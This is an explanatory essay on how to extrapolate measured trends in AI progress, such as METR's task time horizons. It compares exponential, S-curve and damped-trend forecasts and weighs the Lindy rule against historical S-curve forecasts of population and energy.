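# Trend continuation or S-curve saturation as the default in forecasting AI progress

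## The question and the three curves

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from a measured trend. A forecaster who knows why the measure has been rising can reason about when it will stop. Without that knowledge, the forecaster must still extend the trend, and in practice chooses among three curves: the measure keeps growing at the same rate, levels off at a limit, or grows a little more slowly in each period. The three curves nearly coincide over a short period but can differ by a factor of thirty or more over a long one, which directly affects forecasts of how soon AI might transform the world.

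One measure of AI progress is the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures that length by the time a skilled person needs for the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, at 2 seconds, which is less than a person takes to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Revised estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 (March 2023) at three and a half minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at one hour, GPT-5 (August 2025) at a little over three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at five hours and twenty minutes. The length grew almost ten-thousandfold in under seven years. How should someone with only these points extend the curve?

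METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. To find it, Kwa and colleagues timed people on a suite of tasks, ran each model on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which the model's success rate fell to one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI runs, since models usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also depends on which tasks are used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, defines it strictly in relation to METR's suite of 228 software tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

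### Exponential growth

A quantity follows an exponential trend when it grows by a constant factor per unit of time. The formula is

y = y0 × 2^(t/d)

where y0 is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. On an ordinary chart such a series lies along the bottom for years and then shoots up. Forecasters therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors, so that the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into log y = log y0 + t/d, which is a straight line that climbs by one doubling every d. To continue an exponential trend is to lay a ruler along the points.

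Kwa and colleagues did this with the time horizon and found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has followed a similar trend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months for leading models between 2010 and 2024. Compute is an input that developers buy, whereas the time horizon measures what the trained models can do.

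Even a straight-line extrapolation depends on which data points the forecaster includes. METR's revised estimates give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 was about five doublings short of a task that takes a person a working month (167 hours). Five doublings take about two years and eight months at the slowest of those rates and less than fifteen months at the fastest.

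Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, ran into this difficulty. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra chose a median forecast of 24 hours to allow for the faster recent pace. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecasts for software were much too conservative. That estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. The difficulty remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

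### The S-curve

An S-curve, or sigmoid, grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off. Its standard form is the logistic curve:

y = K/(1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. The number r sets the speed of early growth. The inflection point, t0, is when the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. At t = t0 the exponent is zero and the denominator is 2, so a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at exactly half the ceiling.

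Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the formula is approximately K × e^(r(t - t0)), an exponential with a doubling time of about 0.693/r. Long after t0, the exponential term approaches zero and y approaches K.

On this curve, the growth rate equals the original rate r multiplied by 1 - y/K, the unused share of the ceiling. A quantity at 3% of its ceiling grows at 97% of its original rate, and one at 50% grows at half its original rate. Epidemics are the textbook example, because almost everyone an infected person meets early on can catch the disease, but later most of those contacts have already had it.

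Some measures of AI progress have to bend like this because of the way researchers built them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Scores usually stop at 100%, so results flatten as models approach full marks, whatever is happening to the ability underneath. Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon partly because individual benchmarks were saturating faster and faster. (METR does use a logistic curve to compute each model's time horizon, but that curve relates one model's success rate to the length of the task. It is not a forecast of growth.)

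### The damped trend

The damped trend comes from business and economic forecasting and needs less information than the S-curve. The forecaster starts with the latest growth per period and assumes that growth in each later period is a fixed fraction of growth in the period before. This fraction is called the damping parameter, written φ (phi). The trend continues unchanged if φ is 1, and the forecast stays at the last observed value if φ is 0.

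Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year and φ is 0.9. The forecast then adds 0.9 of a doubling in the first year, 0.81 in the second and 0.73 in the third. The slowdown begins at once, whereas growth on an S-curve with a distant ceiling may not visibly slow for years. The forecaster does not have to guess a ceiling, but with φ at 0.9, total future growth can never exceed nine doublings.

### The same six points, extended

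Suppose a quantity takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in six successive years. An exponential with a doubling time of one year fits them perfectly. A logistic curve with the same early growth rate and a ceiling of 1,000 fits every value to within about 3%, reaching 31 instead of 32 at the sixth point. With a ceiling of 1,000,000, the logistic curve fits even more closely. Real AI measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish between these curves. For example, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

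| Forecast | 1 year after the last point | 5 years after | 10 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend, doubling every year | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | 60 | 506 | 970 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000,000 | 64 | 1,023 | 31,728 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 60 | 412 | 1,861 |

After one doubling of the exponential trend, the four forecasts are within 7% of each other. After ten doublings, the highest is 34 times the lowest. The S-curve with the high ceiling stays close to the exponential trend throughout, so a forecaster who predicts an S-curve without giving a ceiling has said very little. The damped trend is below the S-curve with the low ceiling after five years but above it after ten, so neither of these slower forecasts is always the more cautious one.

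The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the ceiling, and early data are a poor guide to it. The left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, and small differences in the points there can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own series.

### A true slogan without a date

People who doubt steep AI forecasts often reply that all exponentials become S-curves. Scott Alexander, a blogger who argues against using this claim as a forecast, agrees in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that every process of growth eventually meets physical or practical limits. But the claim doesn't include a date for the slowdown. Both S-curves in the table are consistent with it, though one reaches its inflection point five years after the last observation and the other after fifteen.

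Someone who draws a straight line on a logarithmic chart only has to believe that the trend will last through the forecast period, not forever. The doubters fairly object to charts that don't say where the forecast ends, because readers may extend the line as far as they like.

The date matters most in forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows how far along any of today's measures such AI would lie. If it lay three doublings beyond the last point of the made-up series, all four forecasts would reach it within a year of one another. If it lay ten doublings beyond, the exponential trend would reach it in ten years and the high S-curve soon after, but the low S-curve and the damped trend would never reach it.

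### What it means not to know the mechanism

In forecasting, a default is the assumption a forecaster makes about a trend when they do not know its causes or do not trust the explanations of them. They have the past data points but no usable account of what the growth depends on, how much of that is left, or what might replace it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people can still catch it does not need a default, because they can calculate where the curve will flatten.

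Forecasters understand AI progress less well than they understand the epidemic, but it isn't a complete mystery. Alexander points out that forecasters know how data centres work and how much they cost to build. They are unsure how long researchers can keep finding ways around shortages of training data. They also have no settled explanation for scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve predictably as developers add compute and data, and they don't know whether those laws might stop holding.

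A forecaster who has a detailed causal model of AI progress but distrusts it can still need a default, much like a forecaster who has no model. They may give the model only half the weight, because its inputs are guesses or because similar models have failed before, and a default has to supply the other half.

### Four positions

Alexander's own answer is continuation. He argues that under true ignorance, a forecaster should expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule of thumb called the Lindy rule.

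*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses METR's own data to argue for saturation. It splits progress into two S-curves, one for base models and one for the reasoning abilities that developers have added since 2024. It estimates that the base curve passed its inflection point in September 2024 and that the reasoning curve would pass its own soon after the paper appeared, so the combined forecast levels off in the near future.

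Some researchers who study forecasting in general advocate damping, including Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie, who introduced the damped trend in 1985. They base their case on how simple methods perform across large collections of unrelated series, not on anything particular to AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers modeling the causes of progress to choosing a default. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and from METR's guess that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It concluded that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A curve fitted to past data has no term for that kind of feedback. A forecast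 that models the feedback depends on how accurately it describes the causes.

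## The case for continuation: a trend of unknown cause lasts about as long again

Scott Alexander made the case for continuation in May 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He begins with forecasters who kept predicting that trends would level off when they didn't: United Nations demographers with falling birth rates, energy analysts with solar power, and a Wharton team whose curve for METR's time horizon fell short of the next model's result. Alexander picked these examples because the forecasts failed, so they show only that people sometimes predict a leveling off too early, and he needs a further argument to say how long a trend should last.

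The argument for continuation is the Lindy rule, by which a trend of unknown cause has about as long left as it has already lasted. Alexander explains the rule with the example of someone who walks past a geyser and sees a sign giving the time since its last eruption. The walker has no other clue to how often the geyser erupts. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, one in the next hour would be a remarkable coincidence, because the walker would have arrived at the very end of an enormously long wait. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely.

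Alexander then asks people who claim that AI progress will never reach some alarming level whether they are modelling its causes or treating AI as a black box and looking only at its past record. If they are modelling the causes, he argues, they should have worked out how fast data centres will grow and algorithms will improve, and they should be able to explain where existing models, such as the AI Futures Project's, go wrong. If they are treating AI as a black box, they should explain why they don't use the Lindy rule.

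The rule is a bigger problem for confident sceptics than for cautious ones. It gives even odds that a trend will end before it doubles its age, so a sceptic who thinks only that AI progress will probably slow within ten years can accept the rule and keep that forecast.

### Deriving the rule

Let a be the age of the trend and T the total length of its life, which nobody knows. If the present is a random moment in that life, the fraction already over, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within x more years if T is no more than a + x, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + x). A random number between 0 and 1 is that large with probability 1 - a/(a + x), so

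chance of ending within x years = x/(a + x)

The geyser that erupted ten minutes ago has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of erupting in the next hour. The other geyser has a chance of about one in 900 million.

Alexander counts the current era of AI from 2019, when developers began to scale up language models, which makes the trend seven years old. It therefore has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two more years, a 42% chance of ending within five, and a 50% chance of ending within seven. The 95% interval for its remaining duration runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

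Seven years is the median of the trend's remaining life, although Alexander writes that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has. The mean is infinite because very long lives are too likely for it to settle at any finite value. The trend has a one in ten chance of lasting at least 63 more years and a one in a hundred chance of lasting at least 693. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that the median and the mean of the remaining life cannot both always equal the age, so people who use the rule have to choose one. If seven years were the mean, the median would be only 2.9 years, and the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 40%.

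### From the Berlin Wall to Broadway

The astrophysicist Richard Gott thought of the argument on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He reasoned that he had a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for at least another two years and eight months, and at most another 24 years. It fell 20 years later. Gott assumed that an observer's position is not special unless there is evidence that it is, which he called the Copernican principle. He published the method in *Nature* in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) and applied it to the human species, estimating with 95% confidence a total lifespan of 0.2 million to 8 million years.

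The other name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians talked about how long each other's careers would last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned an anecdote about them into "Lindy's Law" in 1982, and the essayist Nassim Taleb later developed it. Ord believes his paper was the first to set out the mathematical link to Gott's work.

Gott tested his method on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper appeared, and on the 313 heads of state and government then in power. Gott (2007) reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that *Marisol*, which had run for 7 days, ran for 10 more, while *Cats*, which had run for 3,885, ran for 2,663 more. Ord reports that 42 of the shows had closed by 2016, all within their predicted 95% ranges, and that about 94% of the leaders had left office within theirs.

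These results are less impressive than they look, because the ranges are so wide. The range for *Cats* ran from 100 days to 415 years. Ord also shows that the median forecast will be right half the time whatever the true pattern of lifespans, if someone repeats it throughout each life. It is always too short in the first half of a life and too long in the second. It would be right half the time even for people, though nobody should expect an 80-year-old to live to 160.

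Counting from 2019, the Lindy rule would have put the median end date of the AI trend at 2021 if applied in 2020, at 2023 if applied in 2021, and at 2025 if applied in 2022. The trend continued past all three dates. But any trend that is still running has outlasted its early Lindy forecasts, so we can't tell from this record whether AI is now in the first or second half of its run.

### Learning from survival

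Ord gives another derivation that does not assume the present is a random moment. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, and the forecaster begins by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each year the trend survives makes the high values less likely. Pierre-Simon Laplace solved this problem two centuries ago for balls drawn from an urn. After n years without an end, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). A seven-year-old trend therefore has an 11% chance of ending within one year and a 20% chance of ending within two, which is close to Alexander's figure.

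On this account the trend itself has not become any sturdier. The forecaster has simply learned that it was probably one of the sturdier ones all along. Ord shows that the argument still works, with different numbers, if the risk of ending rises with age. In general,

chance of lasting x more years = (a/(a + x))^α

where α depends on how the risk behaves. The formula becomes the Lindy rule when α is 1.

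| What the forecaster assumes | α | Median time left for a trend aged 7 | Chance of an end within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls too low | 0.5 | 21 years | 12% |
| The yearly risk is constant but unknown | 1 | 7 years | 22% |
| The yearly risk rises in proportion to age, at an unknown rate | 2 | 2.9 years | 40% |

Even a forecaster with no idea how large the risk is must assume something about how it changes over time. If it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in later life, the Lindy effect disappears. The risk that the AI trend will end could rise this way, because AI progress depends on exponentially growing amounts of money, chips and electricity, and uses up what is left of them faster every year.

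### Caves's objection: most things have a time scale

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that Gott's derivation fails once the observer knows the phenomenon's age. Before learning the age, the observer has some opinion about how long such things last. Learning it rules out shorter lifespans but doesn't change the relative odds of the longer ones. Gott's rule follows only if the observer believed from the start that the chance of surviving to any given age is inversely proportional to that age. Caves thinks this belief is reasonable only for something with no identifiable time scale.

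Caves's counterexamples all have an obvious timescale. The rule gives a stranger on her 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it a 50% chance of publishing for at least another 123 years. Caves instead assumed that an established journal faces a constant risk of closing, with an average remaining life of about 60 years, roughly a human lifetime, and got 13%. A compromise that kept the 60-year timescale but also counted the journal's long record in its favour gave 30%.

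Caves also offered Gott a bet on the six dogs over ten years old among the 24 that Caves's colleagues owned. He would bet $1,000 on each of the six, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. In a second paper with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) reports that all six had died.

Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the rule was meant only for a dog picked at random. He expected it to do well across all 24 dogs. He also said that he did not know the time scale of such things, not that he believed they had none. He accepts that better information, when it exists, gives a narrower range. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when Gott's paper appeared, and the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. A calculation based on the constitution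 and the fates of earlier presidents gave 226 to 2,796 more days, and Clinton left office after 2,795 more.

So the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, and Ord also says that Gott's argument depends on knowing nothing except the age. They still disagree about whether forecasters know anything useful about the time scale of AI progress. Forecasters certainly know something about very long time scales. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months for another 63 years, it would double more than 100 times and grow by a factor of more than 10^32. The rule gives a one-in-ten chance that the trend will last at least that long, which is implausibly high.

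Ruling out impossibly long continuations changes the near-term forecast less than one might expect. A forecaster who keeps the rule but is sure that the trend can't last another 30 years should raise the chance that it ends within two years from 22% to 27%. If the limit is ten years, the chance rises to 38%. Alexander himself reports that people who model the causes of AI progress think the current pace of scaling can continue for another few years. Anyone who gives that view some weight already has an estimate of how long the trend might last and should not rely on its age alone.

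Gott's presidents also point to an answer missing from Alexander's choice, which is that a sceptic with no model of AI can still know how long similar trends in other technologies lasted. Such records would take precedence over the Lindy rule for the same reason that life tables do in predicting how long a person will live.

### When did the trend begin?

The rule's forecast depends on when the trend began, and AI progress has several plausible start dates. The modern era of deep learning began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Alexander mentions 2017 as well as 2019. The first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in late 2024. The table gives the forecast for each start date, as of May 2026.

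| Start of the trend | Age and median time left | Chance of an end within 2 years | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 58% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| Late 2024 | 1.5 years | 57% | 13% |

Someone who can't choose between 2012, 2019 and late 2024 as the start of the trend could give each a third of the weight, which gives a 31% chance that the trend ends within two years. But each date goes with a different claim. Reasoning models could stop improving while deep learning as a whole continued, and then the forecasts based on 2012 and on late 2024 would both have been reasonable.

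Alexander measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, which favours a late start date here. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half its doubling time for the whole period since 2019. If that speed-up was real, the present trend is only about two years old, and a trend can end by speeding up. Alexander's 22% is the chance that the trend changes within two years, so it includes accelerations, which would count against the sceptics.

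### A moment chosen for its steepness

People wait until a trend has become impressive to ask how long it will last, so they aren't asking at a random moment. Gott made a similar exception for weddings, where he would not use his formula to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come specifically to see it begin.

The forecast depends on when in its life a trend attracts attention. If people notice a trend only in the second half of its life, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years doubles to 44%. If they notice it only in the first half, the chance falls to zero, because at least seven years must remain. Either is possible for AI. On a logistic curve the yearly gains are largest at the inflection point, so a public that responds to the size of the gains will notice the trend late. Specialists who watch growth rates on a logarithmic chart may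 notice it near its start.

Laplace's version of the argument holds up better here because it uses only the fact that the trend has survived. It still assumes that the trend's risk of ending is unrelated to whatever drew people's attention to it. With AI the two are probably related, because attention brings investment, which can prolong a trend but also brings it closer to the limits of what investors can afford.

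### What counts as the end

A trend in AI capabilities may not end on a definite date, as a Broadway show does. It may weaken over several years, pause and resume, or continue because a new method has replaced an old one. Alexander notes that the airspeed record passed through three or four generations of aircraft technology, each with its own limit. Someone who applied the rule to propeller aircraft would have used a different age, and reached a different forecast, than someone who applied it to the record itself. Alexander concedes that he doesn't know what his assumed distribution of lifetimes means for AI.

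A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by defining the end in advance, for instance as the moment when the growth rate has fallen to half its earlier level. On a logistic curve, that is the inflection point. But a damped trend with φ at 0.9 per year takes more than six years to lose half its growth rate. It would count as continuing all that time, although after six years it would already be well below the straight line.

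It is also unclear what could prove the rule wrong. Ord separates an empirical Lindy effect, which researchers can look for in recorded lifespans, from an epistemic one, which describes how an ignorant person's estimates should change. Alexander's argument is epistemic, so no single outcome for AI could refute it. Testing for the empirical effect would require many past trends with agreed start and end dates.

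### Extending an S-curve a short way

A more modest argument for continuation avoids most of these difficulties. It assumes, as sceptics do, that AI progress follows an S-curve, and it covers only the near future. On a logarithmic chart, most of an S-curve is nearly straight, steep at the start and flat at the end. The next short stretch after a random point on the curve will therefore usually look much like the last one.

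For a logistic curve, one can calculate how far ahead this holds. Suppose a forecaster knows the current growth rate exactly and assumes it will not change. The forecast will always be too high, by an amount that depends on how close the curve is to its ceiling. The table gives the error at the worst possible point, with the curve's early doubling time as the unit. The middle column converts that unit using METR's long-run figure of 196 days.

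| How far ahead | At 196 days per doubling | Largest possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling time | 6 months | 6% |
| 2 doubling times | 13 months | 26% |
| 3 doubling times | 19 months | 67% |
| 5 doubling times | 32 months | 268% |

So a forecaster can extend the line for about a year without knowing where the ceiling is. An error of 26% would be hard to detect, because the top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom. At the pace since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, the same two doublings take only six months.

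A forecaster also needs to use the current growth rate, because a line fitted to many years of data includes the faster growth of the past. If a quantity is at half its ceiling, a forecast that uses the original rate will be 50% too high after one doubling time. Even with a perfect measurement of today's growth, a forecast nearly three years ahead could be more than three and a half times too high.

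## The case for saturation: growth runs into limits

A forecaster who extends an S-curve in a straight line for a year or so won't be far wrong, so the case for saturation is about longer forecasts. Growth uses up something, such as customers, fuel, money or room for improvement in a design, and faster growth uses it up sooner. Even a very distant limit doesn't delay saturation for long. If the limit is a thousand times higher than a sceptic thought, there is room for only ten more doublings, which would take about five years and four months at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days.

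Sceptics can therefore misjudge a limit badly and still be roughly right about when growth will reach it. But they need some idea of what the limit is, and that depends on which resources the growth uses up.

### What runs out

The simplest limit on growth is a finite pool. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and sales of a new product slow as fewer people are left to buy it. *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion* (Lyneis, 1993) describes the last stage of a market, when only the laggards have yet to buy. The size of the pool sets the ceiling, and a forecaster can often count it in advance. But the count can be wrong if the product changes. One telephone per household was the right ceiling until mobile phones raised it to one per person.

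Growth that depends on a resource that isn't replenished may end in decline rather than a lasting plateau. In *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2025) give the example of yeast in a sealed container with a fixed amount of sugar. The population rises, holds steady briefly and then declines.

Physics can also limit a design. An engine that runs on steam at 500°C and cooling water at 25°C can turn at most 61% of the heat into work, however well engineers build it. A forecaster can calculate this ceiling before anyone builds the engine. But the ceiling applies only to heat engines, so it doesn't limit a fuel cell, which makes electricity without burning its fuel.

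In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987), the economist Robert Ayres describes technical progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. His example of a barrier is navigation at sea, which required a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that pendulum clocks could not do this. Spring-driven clocks could, but manufacturers could not easily make good spring steel until the 1740s. So people knew the old design's limit for decades without knowing when a better one would arrive. Ayres concludes that barriers and breakthroughs are not random but that their timing is very hard to predict.

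Growth can also slow because each further gain costs more than the last. Ayres argues that research yields the most just after a breakthrough, then less and less as researchers use up the opportunities it opened. Progress can continue as long as budgets grow fast enough, so there is no fixed ceiling.

Suppose each doubling of performance costs four times as much as the one before, and spending doubles every year. Performance then doubles every two years, and a chart of it shows no sign of diminishing returns. If spending stops growing, the next doubling takes more than four years, the one after it 17, and the one after that 69.

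Rising cost is probably the best reason to expect AI progress to slow. No budget can keep up for long with training compute that doubles every five to six months. Forecasters have to look at investment and construction plans to predict when chips, power or money will run short, because the trend in performance won't show it.

### Verhulst's brake

The S-curve began as a theory of population. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst accepted Thomas Malthus's claim that a population with plenty of land grows exponentially, and the American censuses from 1790 to 1840 supported it. Once farmers had occupied all the good land, though, Verhulst expected growth to slow. He subtracted a brake from the exponential formula:

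dp/dt = mp - np²

Here p is the population, m is its unhindered growth rate and n is the strength of the brake. Growth stops when p reaches the ceiling, m/n. Verhulst named the resulting curve "logistic".

A shortage of land explains why growth should slow, but not why the slowdown should take this form. Verhulst acknowledged this in his 1845 memoir, which Shulman's *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (1997) translates in part. He wrote that one could make "an infinite number of hypotheses" about the slowdown and that he had chosen the simplest.

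The choice of formula greatly changed the ceiling. According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015), Verhulst's first formula gave Belgium a maximum population of 6.6 million. A revised formula also fitted the past but gave 9.4 million. MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, puts the actual population at 9,581,000 in 1967, and by 2015 it was 11 million.

The biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve in 1920. They fitted it to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197 million. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940), Pearl, Reed and Kish compared the forecast with three new censuses. It was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. They then refitted the curve with the new data and lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The population passed 200 million in 1968, when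 the original curve predicted 166 million.

Few forecasters will ever have better data than Pearl and Reed, who had 120 years of census figures and whose curve put the inflection point only four years after the last census they used. Their forecast worked for decades, but their ceiling was much too low. Pearl and colleagues had warned that the curve would hold only if the conditions of growth did not change seriously, but a forecaster usually can't know whether those conditions will change.

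Pearl's forecasts for world population were no more accurate. He first put the limit at 2 billion people, which the population passed by 1930. Time's *Science* reported his later forecast that it would level off at 2.6 billion in about 160 years, but it passed that figure in the early 1950s.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois let the ceiling rise with the population, because more people means more inventors. Their formula fit past population data but gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026, when the actual figure is a little over 8 billion.

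Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska find that the growth rate of the world's population rose along with its size from about the year 700 until about 1968, and has fallen since. The long acceleration ended within a decade of von Foerster's paper because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food. This helps the sceptics' case because it shows that a trend can turn down for a reason unrelated to the limits people were watching. Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research depend on a similar feedback, which something unexpected could also weaken.

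### From hybrid corn to world energy

The S-curve has a better record in describing how technologies spread. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that hybrid corn had replaced ordinary seed along similar S-curves in different American states, though the switch started later and took longer in some states than in others. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield studied 12 industrial innovations and proposed that firms copy an innovation sooner if it is more profitable and requires less investment.

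Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, turned this work into a forecasting method. They assumed that once a new technology has taken a few percent of a market from an old one, it will take the rest along a logistic curve. If f is the new technology's share, the ratio f/(1 - f) doubles at regular intervals. The ratio doubles 6.6 times as the share rises from 1% to 50%, and another 6.6 times as it rises to 99%. The model fitted a wide range of replacements, including those in steel, paint and turpentine production.

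The main advantage of this method is that forecasters don't have to guess the ceiling, because a market share can't exceed 100%. They only need the speed, which they can estimate from the first few percent of the replacement.

The physicist Cesare Marchetti applied the method to energy, treating wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as competitors for one market. Marchetti and Nakicenovic reported about 300 examples, all with a good fit, in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979). They found that a new energy source takes about a century to grow from 1% to 50% of the world market, regardless of changes in prices and politics.

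The forecasts were much less accurate than the fits. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared Marchetti's forecasts for the end of the century with what happened.

| Source | Forecast share of world energy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |

Marchetti blamed the failure on laws that stopped power plants from burning gas. Devezas and colleagues think he left out a competitor, energy efficiency. When they count the energy saved by efficiency as a separate source, the logistic pattern returns. Modis (2024) fitted the same kind of model to data since 1965 and found a pattern very different from that of the previous hundred years. An analyst who can choose the competitors and the starting date so freely can nearly always find S-curves in the past.

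The 100% limit is also less helpful than it looks, because in a market with several competitors, a technology usually stops growing well before it reaches that limit, when a newer one starts to replace it. Oil began to displace coal while coal was still plentiful, just as coal had displaced wood. Marchetti and Nakicenovic acknowledge that their model can't predict when a new technology will appear, so it can't predict these lower ceilings either.

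### How well a technology works

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, made the S-curve popular as a description of performance in the 1980s. He argued that research on a new technology achieves little at first, then a great deal, and then less again as the technology approaches its physical limits. He wanted managers to notice the last stage early enough to switch to a successor. (Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis later tested this on many technologies and found that a single S-curve often describes them badly.)

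Foster plotted performance against effort rather than time. Using his curve to predict when a developer will run into diminishing returns therefore also requires knowing how fast the effort will grow. A developer who doubles spending every year moves along the curve faster and faster, so improvement can look strong until shortly before it stops.

The evidence for S-curves in adoption doesn't carry over to performance. Adoption has a natural maximum, and it spreads much as a disease does, because people who have adopted a product persuade others to do so. Performance has no natural maximum except on scales that stop at 100%, and any physical limit applies only to one particular design. The number of people who use AI must level off at or below the world's population, but we can't infer from that how capable the models will become. They could stop improving next year while adoption continued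 for decades.

### One S-curve on top of another

People who expect AI progress to continue can accept that every design saturates, because they expect a new one to take over each time and overall growth to continue. Pearl and Reed similarly suggested that population might follow a succession of logistic curves, each starting well before the last had finished, so that no plateau would ever appear.

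Such a total can look much like an exponential. Suppose each design has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, the designs arrive at regular intervals, and each one at first grows twice as fast as the total. The total then stays within 6% of an exact exponential, so nobody could see the separate curves in data as noisy as METR's.

But developers have to keep finding new designs. To sustain a doubling every 196 days, they would need a design with a tenfold higher ceiling about every 21 months. At the pace since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, they would need one every ten months. Nothing guarantees that new designs will arrive this quickly. Ayres notes that even when everyone recognised a barrier, inventors typically worked on it for years, and sometimes decades, before they had a working prototype.

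Ayres also gives a reason for more optimism. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers claiming the telephone on the same day in 1876, and many other inventions had several independent inventors. This would rarely happen if breakthroughs were strokes of luck, which suggests that when the necessary parts exist and the reward is large, someone will put them together fairly soon. In AI, the reward is enormous and thousands of people are looking for breakthroughs, but they can't be sure that the necessary parts exist.

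The argument for saturation is also incomplete, because evidence that one design is near its limit does not show that overall progress is about to flatten. The paper with two S-curves estimates that base models passed their inflection point in September 2024. Even if they did, a forecaster who then predicted a slowdown in AI overall would have been wrong, because reasoning models appeared that same autumn and progress sped up.

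A single S-curve can't explain that acceleration. The British statistician Udny Yule pointed out in 1925 that the percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the beginning. If the rate is steadily rising, he wrote, the population may be passing from a slower curve to a faster one, or may be a mixture of two populations on separate curves. If the speed-up in METR's series since 2024 is real, sceptics need at least two curves to describe the past, and they have to explain why there won't be a third.

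### The AI winters

AI has had two long slumps, known as the AI winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000, when governments and companies lost faith in the field's promises and cut its funding. Sceptics can cite these as two occasions when one S-curve levelled off and the next did not start soon enough to sustain progress.

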